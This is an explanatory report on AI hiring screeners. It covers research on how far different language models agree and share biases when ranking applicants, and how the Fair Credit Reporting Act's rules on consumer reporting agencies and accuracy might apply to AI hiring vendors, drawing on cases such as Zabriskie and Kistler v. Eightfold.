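The problem with human raters affects a newer test less because only the cover letter varies. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models each write a letter for the same 500 candidates. Nine commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek then scored the applications. When they scored only the letters, their rankings of the eleven versions had an average correlation of 0.63. All nine gave lower marks to letters from two small models that people can run free on a laptop. If Ruth used one of these small models, she would be at a disadvantage at every hospital that used any of the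 nine to score applications.

The disadvantage shrinks when the evaluator also has the candidate's CV. The correlation between rankings of the letters then falls to 0.27, and even in the worst combination of writing tools, only about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lose their place to weaker ones. The nine models' rankings of the candidates themselves were far more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.92. But Pagan and colleagues filled half of each pool with close matches for the job and half with middling ones, and competent evaluators should agree on such an obvious difference.

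Other researchers have found much less agreement. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a study of automated résumé screening, three language models gave differing final verdicts on 39% of résumés. This does not necessarily contradict Pagan and colleagues, because models can rank people alike and still differ in how strict they are. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) had four models score résumés from 0 to 100 and compared the scores with the same models' yes-or-no decisions. The score that best separated a yes from a no ranged from 53 to 73 across models. If two hospitals both set a pass mark of 60, Ruth could pass at one and fail at the other even if their models ranked all the applicants identically. If both hospitals instead interviewed their top twenty applicants, the difference in strictness would not affect her result.

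The order in which a model receives résumés can also change the result. *Can AI Judge You?* found that all four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Ruth's résumé will sometimes come first and sometimes second, which makes the verdicts on her less uniform, but the added variation is due to luck.

### Where the agreement comes from

Models from different companies may agree because they have learned to recognise good applicants or because they have picked up the same prejudices. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied ten open models from ten providers, each in two versions. The base version has only been trained to predict text. The post-trained version has also been trained to follow instructions and give useful answers, and is the kind a screening vendor would normally use.

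The researchers gave each model a job and two short applicant profiles and asked whom to interview. The profiles came from the same distribution, so neither applicant had an advantage on average. For each pair, they varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age, and they repeated every choice 20 times. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person more than half the time. This would happen to about 1% of applicants if the models chose independently and to half if they agreed completely.

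The result was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. Most of the increase probably reflects better judgement, because the post-trained models gave more weight to whether an applicant's skills, degree and previous job fitted the vacancy. But post-training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose an older applicant, and eight of the ten models shifted this way. About 20% of applicants over 40 were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training produced no such consistent shift for race or gender, and the models tended, if anything, to favour Black and female applicants.

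So post-training can make each model a better judge while making it harder for some people to find one that will accept them. The profiles were much shorter than real résumés, and the models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the percentages may not hold for the products employers buy. Still, ten companies that trained their models separately mostly ended up with the same bias against older applicants, so variety among providers may not protect applicants from a shared bias.

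### What changing provider would do

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of using different models by simulating employers that all had the same job to fill. Each employer ranked the 60 applicants from the résumé test and interviewed the top quarter. When all the employers used the same model, they interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants got no interview anywhere. When 20 employers each used a model picked at random, the figure was about 20%. It would have been 0.3% if those employers had ranked applicants independently and at random. Using different models therefore removed most of the systemic rejection, but far more remained than there would have been with independent rankings. Some of the remaining rejection was surely deserved, since a few applicants may have suited the job badly.

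Choosing each company's latest model, or different models from one company, led to somewhat more systemic rejection than choosing at random, but the difference was small compared with the effect of everyone using the same model. Ruth would gain a lot if the second hospital used a different model from the first, and only a little more if that model also came from a different company.

These percentages assume that employers do not adjust their offers to fill a fixed number of jobs. When Kim and colleagues added this adjustment, the results matched the theory of Peng and Garg described earlier. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found work got employers they liked better. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job in that case, but raised it about sevenfold when firms ranked people at random. Firms hired the best people when they used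 the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike than randomly selected models. An employer may therefore have a good reason to choose the same kind of model as its rivals.

Variety can also come from how a vendor uses a model. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four wordings of the instructions. They found that the models were similar, but that people rarely failed with all of them. Changing only the instructions to a single model also changed some of its predictions. This supports the guess that vendors restore some variety when they write their own criteria, although none of the wordings came from a vendor.

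How much models agree also depends on what they have to judge. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had several models score the same texts for various qualities. The average correlation between models was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity. Hiring was not among the tasks, but if the pattern holds there, two hospitals that screen for nursing experience will get more similar answers than two that screen for "cultural fit". The disagreement about fit would probably help Ruth only by chance.

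An employer might instead ask several models about each applicant and follow the majority. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of exam questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and often outvoted those that were right. A recruiter who reviewed the applicants on whom the models disagreed could correct some of these mistakes, but not those where every model was wrong.

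The number of providers in a market is therefore a poor measure of how many separate chances an applicant has. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave and checking the results against actual failures. In hiring, a regulator would do this by giving the same résumés to the products that different employers use, with each employer's own instructions and pass mark, and counting the applicants that every product rejects.

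## Which shared evaluators the law treats as credit bureaus

The FCRA covers a shared evaluator only if the company fits the definition of a consumer reporting agency and what it supplies fits the definition of a consumer report. The number of organisations that share the evaluator does not decide this. A background-check company with a handful of customers has all the main duties of a credit bureau, while a company that scores the same people for different shops may have none of them. Courts have applied these definitions to a professional network, a fraud score and a mortgage program, and all three companies fell outside the Act, for different reasons.

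### Two definitions that depend on each other

The statute defines a consumer reporting agency as a person or company that meets four conditions:

- It works for fees or dues, or as a non-profit cooperative.
- It regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, at least as part of what it does.
- Its purpose in doing so is to furnish consumer reports to third parties.
- It uses some means of interstate commerce, such as the telephone or the internet.

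A consumer report is a communication of information that meets three more:

- It comes from a consumer reporting agency.
- It bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life.
- Someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for personal credit or insurance, for a job, or for some other purpose that the Act authorises.

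The definitions are circular, because an agency is a company that furnishes consumer reports and a consumer report is something that comes from an agency. Courts resolve this by looking at what the company intends. If it gathers information on people so that others can decide whether to hire them, it is an agency and what it sends out is a consumer report. The same information from a company with a different purpose is not a consumer report, even if a hospital uses it to reject Ruth.

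Several of these conditions are easy to meet. Screening vendors charge fees and use the internet. The "third parties" condition excludes a hospital that builds a scoring program for its own use, because the hospital reports only to itself. The list of traits is very broad. The Northern District of California's *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015) cites rulings that a person's addresses and former employers can bear on these traits, and that a report labelling someone "high risk" did. A score for how well Ruth suits a ward would surely count.

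Employment purposes include promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring. Whether a report counts as a consumer report can depend more on how the agency expects it to be used than on how the customer uses it. In a 1998 case that the *Sweet* decision describes, someone told a credit bureau that he wanted a man's report for employment purposes, then used it to investigate the man's company. The court still treated it as a consumer report because the bureau had expected it to be used for employment purposes.

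The Act also exempts any report that contains only the reporter's own transactions or experiences with the consumer. Ruth's bank can tell another lender that she missed a payment without becoming a credit bureau. FTC staff once advised that the exemption covered a former employer who told an agency about a worker, but not the agency when it passed this on to the next employer, because the agency had never employed the worker.

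### LinkedIn's list of references

Tracee Sweet sent her résumé to a hospitality company through LinkedIn, had an interview and heard she would get the job. Then the company called back to say it had checked some references and changed its mind. Sweet had not supplied any. LinkedIn sold subscribers a feature called Reference Search, which showed a member's past employers and listed people in the subscriber's network who might have worked at the same places at the same time. LinkedIn did not tell members when someone ran a search on them. Sweet and three others sued, arguing that the search results were consumer reports.

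Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal dismissed the case in April 2015 on four grounds. He held first that the employment histories fell under the exemption for a company's own transactions or experiences, because members had given them to LinkedIn. This stretches the exemption, because LinkedIn had only Sweet's word that she had worked at a hotel, while the hotel itself knew this first hand. FTC staff had taken a stricter view of a bank that wanted to pass on what its customers wrote in loan applications about their dealings with other firms. Grewal replied that the bank's customers had not written this information for the bank to share, while LinkedIn's members publish their histories so that others will see them.

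For the same reason, he held that LinkedIn was not acting as an agency when it published the histories. It was carrying out its members' wish to share information, and FTC staff had advised that a company does not become an agency merely by passing on information with the consumer's consent to provide a service the consumer asked for.

The other two grounds concerned the list of possible references. The list described other people and did not show that Sweet knew them, so Grewal found that it did not bear on her character. He also found that LinkedIn expected employers to use it to find people to talk to, not as evidence about the candidate. LinkedIn had argued that the list was like a telephone directory, which does not become a consumer report when an employer uses it to reach an applicant's colleagues. The finding about expected use was generous to LinkedIn, which had also advertised the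 feature as a way to get "the real story on any candidate".

Vendors of AI hiring tools can use some of this reasoning. ZwillGen, a law firm, suggests that if a score is based largely on what applicants submit, a court might conclude that the applicants control the algorithm's inputs. But the comparison with LinkedIn is limited, because Ruth uploads her résumé for the hospital to read and has not asked anyone to rate it. The vendor also means its rating to influence the decision directly, unlike a list of telephone numbers.

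A harder case would be a company like pymetrics, which scored applicants on games that it ran itself. It could argue that the results were its own experience with each applicant, much as a bank's payment records are its own experience with a customer. An opponent could reply that the score also depended on how other people played, including the employees pymetrics compared the applicant with. No court seems to have decided the point.

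### A risk score for returning a purchase

The Retail Equation helps shops detect fraudulent returns. When a customer tries to return something, the shop can request a risk score from the company and refuse the return if the score is bad. Customers alleged that the company calculated these scores from their purchases, returns and identity documents, and from data on people it thought were connected to them. The *Hayden et al v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2020) complaint names Best Buy, Gap and Home Depot among the shops that supplied the data. According to Inside Class Actions, a law firm's blog, the case involves twelve retailers.

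If these allegations are true, the company was a shared evaluator much like a credit bureau, pooling information from many businesses and returning a verdict on each person. The customers also wanted it to have the duties of a credit bureau. They complained that it had wrongly marked them as fraudsters, would not show them their scores or full files, and gave them no way to dispute the information it held.

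In *Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2022), Judge David Carter of the Central District of California dismissed the customers' FCRA claims for good. The Act borrows its definition of credit from another statute, which defines it as a right to defer payment. A shop that takes back a pair of shoes is not letting the customer defer payment, because the customer has already paid. The customers argued that they were the creditors and the shop owed them a refund. Carter answered that the score would then not concern the consumer's eligibility for credit, as the Act requires it to.

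One shop's contract called The Retail Equation a "consumer reporting agency" producing "consumer reports". Carter held that this made no difference, since the definition depends on what the information is for. If shops had used the score to hire cashiers, the company would presumably have counted as an agency whatever it called itself. In a 2013 notice, the FTC similarly warned background-check companies that it was not enough to say they were not agencies.

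The decision is open to question because Carter analysed only credit. The Act's other authorised purposes include a legitimate business need in a transaction the consumer started, and returning shoes looks like such a transaction. In 1974 a federal court in Arizona held that warnings to shops about customers who might write bad cheques were consumer reports, partly because shops would use them to decide whether to accept a cheque. Carter did let the customers continue with a claim for invasion of privacy.

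The eligibility requirement limits the Act, but it should not help hiring vendors much. Their customers use the scores to choose whom to hire, and the statute names employment as one of the uses it covers.

### Fannie Mae's mortgage software

*Zabriskie* is the most important of these cases for AI because it concerned software. Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders so that the lenders have money for new ones. It licenses a program called Desktop Underwriter to many lenders, who use it to find out in advance whether Fannie Mae would buy a particular loan. The lender enters the borrower's details and pays a credit bureau for a report, which goes into the program. The program then applies Fannie Mae's rules and returns its findings.

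In 2008 Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sold their house in a short sale, meaning that their lender agreed to let them sell it for less than they owed. Fannie Mae would buy a new loan two years after a short sale, but only seven years after a foreclosure, in which the lender takes the house. The credit bureaus had no payment code for a short sale and recorded this one in various ways, three times with the code 9. Fannie Mae knew that the bureaus used their codes inconsistently, but it had programmed its software to treat a 9 as a sign of foreclosure. So three of the eight findings that lenders obtained on the Zabriskies mentioned a foreclosure that had never happened. Two lenders rejected the couple, even though Kristin had told them about the short sale, and the couple could not refinance for fifteen months.

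A trial judge ruled that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. A jury awarded the Zabriskies $30,000, and the judge added more than $720,000 for their lawyers' fees and costs. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Fannie Mae by two votes to one in January 2019 and replaced its opinion that October.

The January version of the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019) gave two reasons why Fannie Mae was not a credit bureau. First, Fannie Mae did not assemble or evaluate anything, because lenders did that using its software. Judge Clifford Wallace wrote for the majority that the person who uses a tool performs the act, not its maker. Second, Fannie Mae's purpose was not to furnish consumer reports.

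In the October version, the Ninth Circuit kept only the second reason and assumed "without deciding" that Fannie Mae assembles or evaluates information on consumers. The court did not explain the change. Between the two versions, the Zabriskies had asked for a rehearing, and five states and many consumer and workers' groups had filed briefs. The amended opinion replaced the original, so anyone who cites *Zabriskie* for the sentence about tools is citing a withdrawn opinion, not current law. The original did influence at least one case before it was withdrawn. Orrick's *District Court cites 9th Circuit, holds Fannie Mae is not a CRA* (2019) describes a case from that February in which a borrower accused Fannie Mae of forbidding lenders to give him a copy of its findings, and lost.

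### What a company must intend

The reason that survived depends on what "purpose" means. The Zabriskies argued that it should cover the foreseeable result. Lenders would inevitably use the software's findings to decide whether to make a loan, they said, so that use was part of its purpose. They relied partly on a foie gras case in which the same court had interpreted a ban on force-feeding a bird "for the purpose of" enlarging its liver. The court had looked at the nature of the feeding, not the farmer's intent. Wallace replied that a company, unlike a feeding, can have intentions, and that the Act requires the company to intend to furnish consumer reports. In his view, Fannie Mae intended only to tell lenders whether it would buy their loans.

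The Ninth Circuit took this reading partly from *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters*, which another appeals court had decided a few months earlier. Thomson Reuters sold access to a search platform with information about people. It forbade subscribers to use the platform for anything the FCRA covers, such as checking job applicants, and took steps to enforce the ban, so the court in *Kidd* found that the company did not intend to supply consumer reports. A vendor whose product exists to rank job applicants cannot claim that it lacks this intent.

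Judge Robert Lasnik, who dissented, thought Fannie Mae counted as a credit bureau even under the test of intent. The software's findings ran to five or six pages and covered the borrower's credit history, income and risk factors. It had three possible verdicts, and two began with "Approve", one for loans that Fannie Mae would buy and one for loans that it would not. Lasnik argued that "eligible" and "ineligible" would have been enough if Fannie Mae had wanted only to announce what it would buy.

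This is a strong point, because if Fannie Mae approves a loan it will not buy, the approval is useful to the lender only in deciding whether to make the loan. In *McCalmont v. FNMA* (2017), a case on the same facts, a different Ninth Circuit panel had found it plausible that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. But that decision was unpublished, so it did not bind the *Zabriskie* panel.

The majority's reasoning helps hiring vendors less than it first appears, for two reasons. First, Fannie Mae was a prospective buyer of the loan and was announcing its own decision, whereas a vendor does not employ Ruth and has no decision of its own to announce. Second, the majority relied on Congress's plan for Fannie Mae to deal with lenders and not with borrowers, and Congress has made no such plan for companies that rank nurses. A consumer reporting agency must show people their files and have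 trained staff to explain them, and the majority thought Congress had not meant Fannie Mae to do this.

Lasnik pointed out that this result left the Zabriskies with nobody to sue. The bureaus had reported a short sale, and the lenders had relied on the software. In a separate case a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had attributed similar errors to Fannie Mae's misreading of Experian's codes. Fannie Mae had no duty of accuracy under the Act, even though it had introduced the error and was able to correct it for everyone by changing its program in 2013.

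### Kistler v. Eightfold

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc.* (2026), the lawsuit mentioned at the start, raises these questions about a company that sells AI hiring software. The law firm Fisher Phillips thinks it may be the first suit to claim that an AI hiring tool violates the FCRA. Better-known cases such as *Mobley v. Workday* concern discrimination.

Erin Kistler has a degree in computer science and about nineteen years' experience managing products and projects. In December 2025 she applied for several jobs at PayPal, including one as a senior product manager for Venmo. The application pages had Eightfold's name in the web address. She got no interview. Nobody told her that PayPal would obtain a report on her, asked her permission or gave her a copy. She and Sruti Bhaumik, another rejected applicant, want to represent everyone in the same position. They also sue under a California statute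 that allows at least $10,000 in damages from an agency that breaks its rules.

The complaint explains the Match Score using an article by one of Eightfold's engineers. A language model first compares the applicant's jobs and skills with those in the vacancy. The software then calculates more specific features, such as whether the job would be a natural next step for the applicant and how closely the applicant resembles employees who have done well in it. Finally, another model, trained on tens of millions of past applications whose outcomes Eightfold knew, combines the features into the score.

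The dispute is over where the information comes from. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold adds data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, along with location data and records of internet activity, and that it keeps applicants' data and can reuse it when they apply elsewhere. They quote Eightfold's own privacy policy and advertising to support some of this. But they state what Eightfold gathered on Kistler herself only "upon information and belief", which means they have not seen it.

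Eightfold denies that it is a consumer reporting agency. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company describes itself as a software business that neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports. Eightfold also called the FCRA "a lasting solution" to "a different problem", and argued that the Act does not cover every piece of software that handles consumer information.

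The applicants filed the case in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Eightfold moved it to the federal court for the Northern District of California on 2 March, according to AI CERTs (2026), a training company. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) gives the federal case number as 3:26-cv-1768. Some legal sites, such as Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), list it only under its old state number. In July, Eightfold filed its last brief in support of its motion to dismiss, and there seems to be no published ruling yet.

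At this stage the court must assume the facts in the complaint are true if they are specific and plausible, so Eightfold's denial that it compiles dossiers carries less weight now than it would at trial. The court must decide whether a company that did what the applicants describe would be an agency.

Eightfold would meet most of the conditions for being treated as a credit bureau. It charges employers, who use its scores to decide whom to interview. Under *Zabriskie*, the applicants must also show that Eightfold intends to supply reports for this purpose, which should not be difficult, since it advertises the scores as a way to find the best candidates. Eightfold's best argument is probably that the employer does the assembling and evaluating, and that Eightfold only provides the software. This argument becomes stronger if Eightfold turns out not to have used outside data, because the software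 would then process only what the applicant and the employer had put into it. A law firm's note, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, adds that the court might consider the exemption for a company's own transactions or experiences, but that exemption seems unlikely to cover data from GitHub.

### The circular and its withdrawal

The Kistler complaint quotes the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024–06* (2024), the hiring guidance whose list of duties appeared earlier. In it, the CFPB concluded that employers using another company's algorithmic scores must follow the FCRA if the scores are consumer reports, and it thought that many of them are.

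The most far-reaching part was the CFPB's view that a company may be assembling or evaluating information on consumers if it collects their data to train an algorithm that scores workers. Its example was a phone app that monitors drivers, whose developer sells employers a score for each one. The developer could be an agency if it calculated the scores using data from any source other than the employer receiving the report, including the developer's other customers. By this standard, a vendor that trained its model on the records of nurses at other hospitals could qualify even if it looked up nothing about Ruth.

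This reading is debatable. The statute does not say that the information a company assembles must be about the same person as the report. But Congress was worried about files on the person being judged, and a nurse in another city whose record helped train the model is not that person. The CFPB also read the exemption for a company's own transactions or experiences narrowly, saying that it does not apply to a report that includes algorithmic scores of this kind. That would answer a company like pymetrics if it argued that the exemption covers its games.

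In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew the circular along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal had limited legal effect, because the Act still stands and the circular stated that it imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the CFPB. Such guidance never bound the courts, which follow it when they find it persuasive, as the *Zabriskie* majority did with the FTC's. Applicants can still sue, and the Kistler complaint, filed eight months after the withdrawal, relies on the circular.

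The withdrawal signals that the CFPB no longer intends to enforce the Act on these terms. It may also make it harder for applicants to win damages, because those who can't prove a loss can get them only for wilful violations. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an insurer had not violated the Act wilfully, partly because the text was unclear and neither an appeals court nor the FTC had warned it that its reading was wrong. A vendor can now argue that its only warning was one the regulator has since withdrawn. This argument would be weaker for conduct between October 2024 and May 2025, when the circular was in force.

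### Selling a tool and running a service

In the circular, the CFPB also tried to settle whether a software company can be an agency. In 1997, FTC staff considered a program that merged a person's reports from the three nationwide bureaus and removed duplicates. They advised that the program's seller was not an agency because the seller did not assemble or evaluate anything itself, and they repeated this advice in their 2011 summary of the Act. The CFPB thought the advice no longer fitted much of today's software, which vendors often license as a continuing service and maintain themselves. The circular is no longer in effect, so vendors can cite the FTC staff's advice with no opposing guidance from a federal regulator.

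Lasnik had made a similar but more detailed argument in *Zabriskie*. In its advice, the FTC had assumed that the seller had no further connection with the information after selling the program. But Fannie Mae ran its program on its own network, and lenders reached it through a website. Credit bureaus sent their data to that network and paid Fannie Mae a dollar for each report. One clause of the contract described Fannie Mae as the lender's agent in obtaining the data, although another described the lender as using the software to request and analyse it. Fannie Mae alone had also decided that a 9 meant foreclosure.

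Lasnik used the analogy of a laser for measuring distances. A company that sells the laser supplies a tool, but he saw Fannie Mae as more like a company that keeps the laser, measures whatever gap the customer points out, and reports the figures with advice on whether the gap is too wide.

At the hearing, the Zabriskies' lawyer had conceded that Google or Microsoft would not have been an agency if it had made the same program. The January majority saw no reason to treat Fannie Mae differently. But Lasnik thought that before reaching that conclusion about Google, a court would need to know whether the company assembled and evaluated the information at the customer's request, and whether it had any stake in the result.

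The features that Lasnik and the CFPB considered important can be set against the program in the FTC's advice:

| | Supplying a tool | Running an evaluation service |
|---|---|---|
| Where the evaluation happens | On the deployer's computers | On the supplier's network |
| Who obtains the information | The deployer | The supplier, at least in part |
| Who decides what unclear data mean | The deployer | The supplier |
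| After the sale | The supplier has no contact with the data | The supplier processes the data and maintains the software |

By these standards, most AI screening is a service. When Ruth applies to the hospital, her résumé goes to the vendor's system, and the vendor's instructions to the model determine how much a gap in her career counts against her. The hospital sees the ranking and may not be able to find out how the vendor produced it. If the hospital instead ran the vendor's program on its own computers with its own criteria, the vendor would look more like the seller in the FTC's advice. A foundation model provider that sells the vendor access to a model also runs a service, but is one step further from the hospital.

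The distinction makes practical sense, because a company that runs the evaluation for everyone can correct a mistake for everyone, as Fannie Mae eventually did. But no majority in these cases has adopted it. The January version of *Zabriskie*, the only opinion to decide the question for software makers, rejected the distinction, and the court later withdrew that opinion. The judge in *Kistler* is therefore free to decide whether Eightfold assembles and evaluates information itself or only helps employers do so.

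## The duty of accuracy and the lawsuits against background-check companies

If a court decides that Eightfold, or a company like it, is a consumer reporting agency, the company will owe applicants a duty of accuracy. Section 1681e(b) of the U.S. Code requires an agency that prepares a consumer report to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. Courts and regulators have worked out what this means largely in cases against companies that check criminal and eviction records. In these cases, the company has typically attached a genuine court record to the wrong person.

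### Reasonable procedures

This duty concerns how an agency works, so an agency does not break it just by getting something wrong. Suppose a court clerk enters Ruth's name on somebody else's theft conviction, and nothing in the record would make a careful company suspicious. Ruth loses a job because of the false background check, but the company has probably done nothing unlawful. The word "reasonable" lets a court weigh the harm a mistake could do against the cost of preventing it, even though the duty also refers to "maximum possible accuracy".

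A person who sues must usually show that the report was inaccurate and that unreasonable procedures caused the error. Careless work that happens to produce a correct report gives nobody a claim. Juries normally decide what was reasonable. The duty is therefore flexible but hard to plan for, since the statute does not specify how many identifiers a company must compare or how often it must test its results.

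### What counts as inaccurate

Most appeals courts that have considered the question count a report as inaccurate, even if it is literally true, when it is misleading enough to harm the person's chances. In *Twumasi-Ankrah v. Checkr* (2020), the background-check company Checkr told Uber that one of its drivers had been in three accidents, but didn't mention that he was not at fault in some of them. Uber dropped him. The trial judge dismissed his claim because everything in the report was technically correct, but an appeals court revived it.

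A company may be able to protect itself with a warning. In *Erickson v. First Advantage* (2020), a man had volunteered to coach Little League baseball, and a background-check company told the league that a registered sex offender had the same name. The company added that it had matched the record by name alone and that the league should check further. A different appeals court held that the report was neither false nor misleading, because a reasonable reader would not conclude that the coach was the offender. Under this ruling, a company can add a warning instead of improving its matching, and leave the checking to a customer who may not do it. A vendor of AI ratings could try the same defence by telling employers to verify every rating.

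Courts are reluctant to call something inaccurate if nobody can check it. *Mader v. Experian* (2023) concerned a student loan that a borrower believed his bankruptcy had cancelled. The law was unsettled on that question, and the appeals court held that an error counts under the Act only if it is "objectively and readily verifiable". Under this test, Ruth could complain if a model sent the hospital a report that she had never worked in intensive care when her résumé lists four years of it, but she would have little basis to complain about being rated a weak fit.

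It is less clear how the duty of accuracy applies to credit scores. In March and April 2022, a coding change at Equifax lowered the scores of more than 75,000 New Yorkers, according to the law firm Goodwin. In January 2025, Equifax paid New York $725,000 and agreed to adopt reasonable procedures for accuracy. The CFPB fined it $15 million the same month, chiefly over its handling of disputes. The CFPB also objected to the wrong scores, but as an unfair business practice rather than a breach of section 1681e(b).

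Whichever law applies, anyone with the formula and the file can check whether Equifax calculated a score correctly. Courts seem to have said little about scores that are correctly calculated but underestimate someone like Ruth, and a test that demands a verifiable error would probably not count them as inaccurate. If so, the duty of accuracy covers the facts that go into an evaluator and its arithmetic, but not whether its verdict is a good one.

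### How a search finds the wrong person

When Ruth applies for an apartment, the landlord gives a tenant-screening company her name and date of birth, and often her Social Security number. The number would identify her almost perfectly, but most courts leave it out of the records they make public. RealPage, a large tenant-screening company, pointed this out in its defence after the FTC accused it of careless matching. Some records also contain only part of a birth date, or none. So a screening company must often decide from a name and a few other details whether the defendant in a theft case is Ruth.

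Software makes this decision by rule. RealPage's software required an exact match only on the last name, according to the FTC, and accepted approximate matches on the first name, middle name and date of birth. The FTC illustrates the rules with an applicant called Anthony Jones, born on 15 October 1967:

- If the first three letters of the first name agreed, or the names sounded alike, the software accepted the record. Antony, Antonio and Antoinette Jones all matched him if they had the same birthday.
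- If the last name and birth date agreed, the first letter of the first name was enough, so a record for "A. Jones" matched too.
- If the first and last names were identical, and the middle name agreed or was missing, the birth date could be a year out. An Anthony Jones born on 15 October 1968 therefore matched.

Each rule has a sensible purpose, since clerks misspell names, shorten them to initials and mistype years, and a search that requires an exact match will miss genuine records. But Antoinette is a very unlikely misspelling of Anthony. RealPage applied only limited filters to the resulting matches, even for common names, and the FTC alleges that it had no procedure for checking whether the results were accurate. These practices lasted from at least January 2012 until September 2017.

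Because the software follows a rule, every landlord who checks Ruth through the same screening company may see the same stranger's conviction in her report. A landlord who uses another company may see it too if both companies bought their court records from the same supplier. At a credit bureau, a false match can put another person's debts in Ruth's file, which the industry then calls a mixed file.

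### Two kinds of mistake

A company can avoid false matches by requiring more evidence before linking a record to a person, but it will then miss some true matches. This trade-off is severe for people with common names, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose that Ruth's surname is Johnson, and a screening company checks 10,000 applicants with names as common as hers. Each applicant shares a name with 100 other people in the company's criminal-records database. These namesakes' birth dates are spread evenly over 40 years. Their records give a full birth date for 80 of them and only the birth year for the other 20. Of the applicants, 500 have a criminal record of their own, and a fifth of those records also give only the birth year.

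If the company accepts a record only when the full birth date matches, it finds 400 of the 500 real records and misses 100. For an applicant like Ruth, who has no record, the chance that one of the 80 namesakes shares her full birth date is about 0.5%, so about 50 of the 9,500 applicants like her get somebody else's record.

The company could find the missing 100 records by accepting a matching birth year when a record contains nothing more precise. Each namesake has a one in 40 chance of sharing Ruth's birth year. With 20 such records, the chance that at least one matches her is 1 − (39/40)^20, or 40%. The company now finds all 500 real records, but it also reports a false one for about 3,800 people, so nearly nine in ten of the people it reports as having a record have none.

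Middle names help a lot. Suppose half of the year-only records include a middle name, and one namesake in 20 shares Ruth's. If the company requires the middle name to match before accepting a year-only record, it finds half of the 100 records it was missing and adds only about 120 false matches.

| Rule for accepting a record | Real records found, out of 500 | People given a false record, out of 9,500 |
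|---|---|---|
| Full birth date must match | 400 | about 50 |
| Birth year is enough if the record has no full date | 500 | about 3,800 |
| Birth year is enough only with a matching middle name | 450 | about 170 |

The landlord, who pays for the report, would learn about more real offenders under the second rule, while Ruth would much prefer the first. The company therefore has some reason to match loosely, and the duty of accuracy is supposed to restrain it. All three rules are usually right about people with rare names, who have few namesakes. A company that tests its accuracy on all applicants together may therefore see a low error rate even though its rule works badly for people named Johnson.

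### The agencies' cases against screening companies

Six federal cases since 2012 show what regulators consider unreasonable. All of them led to settlements, so no trial tested the allegations.

The earliest of these lawsuits, against HireRight Solutions, was the FTC's first against a company that screens job applicants. The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2012) alleges that HireRight reported criminal records that courts had expunged, listed one offence several times, and gave employers records whose names or birth dates didn't match the applicant's. HireRight could have caught these mismatches by comparing the records with the application. Its $2.6 million penalty was the second largest the FTC had obtained under the Act. But the maximum at the time was $3,500 per violation, so the penalty equalled the maximum for only about 740 violations,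 while HireRight sold reports to thousands of employers.

In 2015 the CFPB took action against General Information Services and an affiliate, which together sold more than 10 million reports on job applicants a year. General Information Services did not require employers to supply middle names, and neither company had a written policy for researching people with common names. The companies also reported dismissed cases and listed misdemeanours as felonies. They had to pay $13 million in all, which is at most $1.30 for each report they sold in a year.

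RealPage settled with the FTC in 2018 over the rules that matched Anthony with Antoinette. The company said the agency had singled it out for an industry-wide problem. The shortage of identifiers in court records does affect the whole industry, but it doesn't explain why RealPage failed to check its results.

AppFolio bought criminal and eviction records from a vendor and put them into reports for property managers. The FTC maintained that a reseller has its own duty to check the records, for instance by looking for signs that one report describes several people. It alleged that AppFolio had kept its procedures despite numerous complaints from applicants. AppFolio settled in 2020 without admitting wrongdoing (AppFolio, 2020). The case is a useful precedent for the chain from foundation model to hospital because it shows that a company can be responsible for errors in what it buys from someone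 else.

The FTC's commissioners approved the AppFolio settlement by four votes to one, with Rohit Chopra dissenting. Chopra (2020) thought that shoddy use of criminal and eviction records was probably common throughout the industry. EPIC's *FTC Settlement Over Tenant Screening Algorithm Lacks Safeguards, Redress for Victims* (2020) also criticises the settlement for giving nothing to people who had lost apartments, since the company paid its penalty to the government.

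By 2023 Chopra was running the CFPB, and that year it and the FTC settled with TransUnion and its rental screening subsidiary for $15 million. This time $11 million went to consumers, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Trans Union settles for 15 million with CFPB and FTC* (2023). The agencies had accused the companies of reporting inaccurate and incomplete eviction records. The companies also failed to tell renters which vendors had supplied the records, according to the CFPB's *TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC*. TransUnion neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

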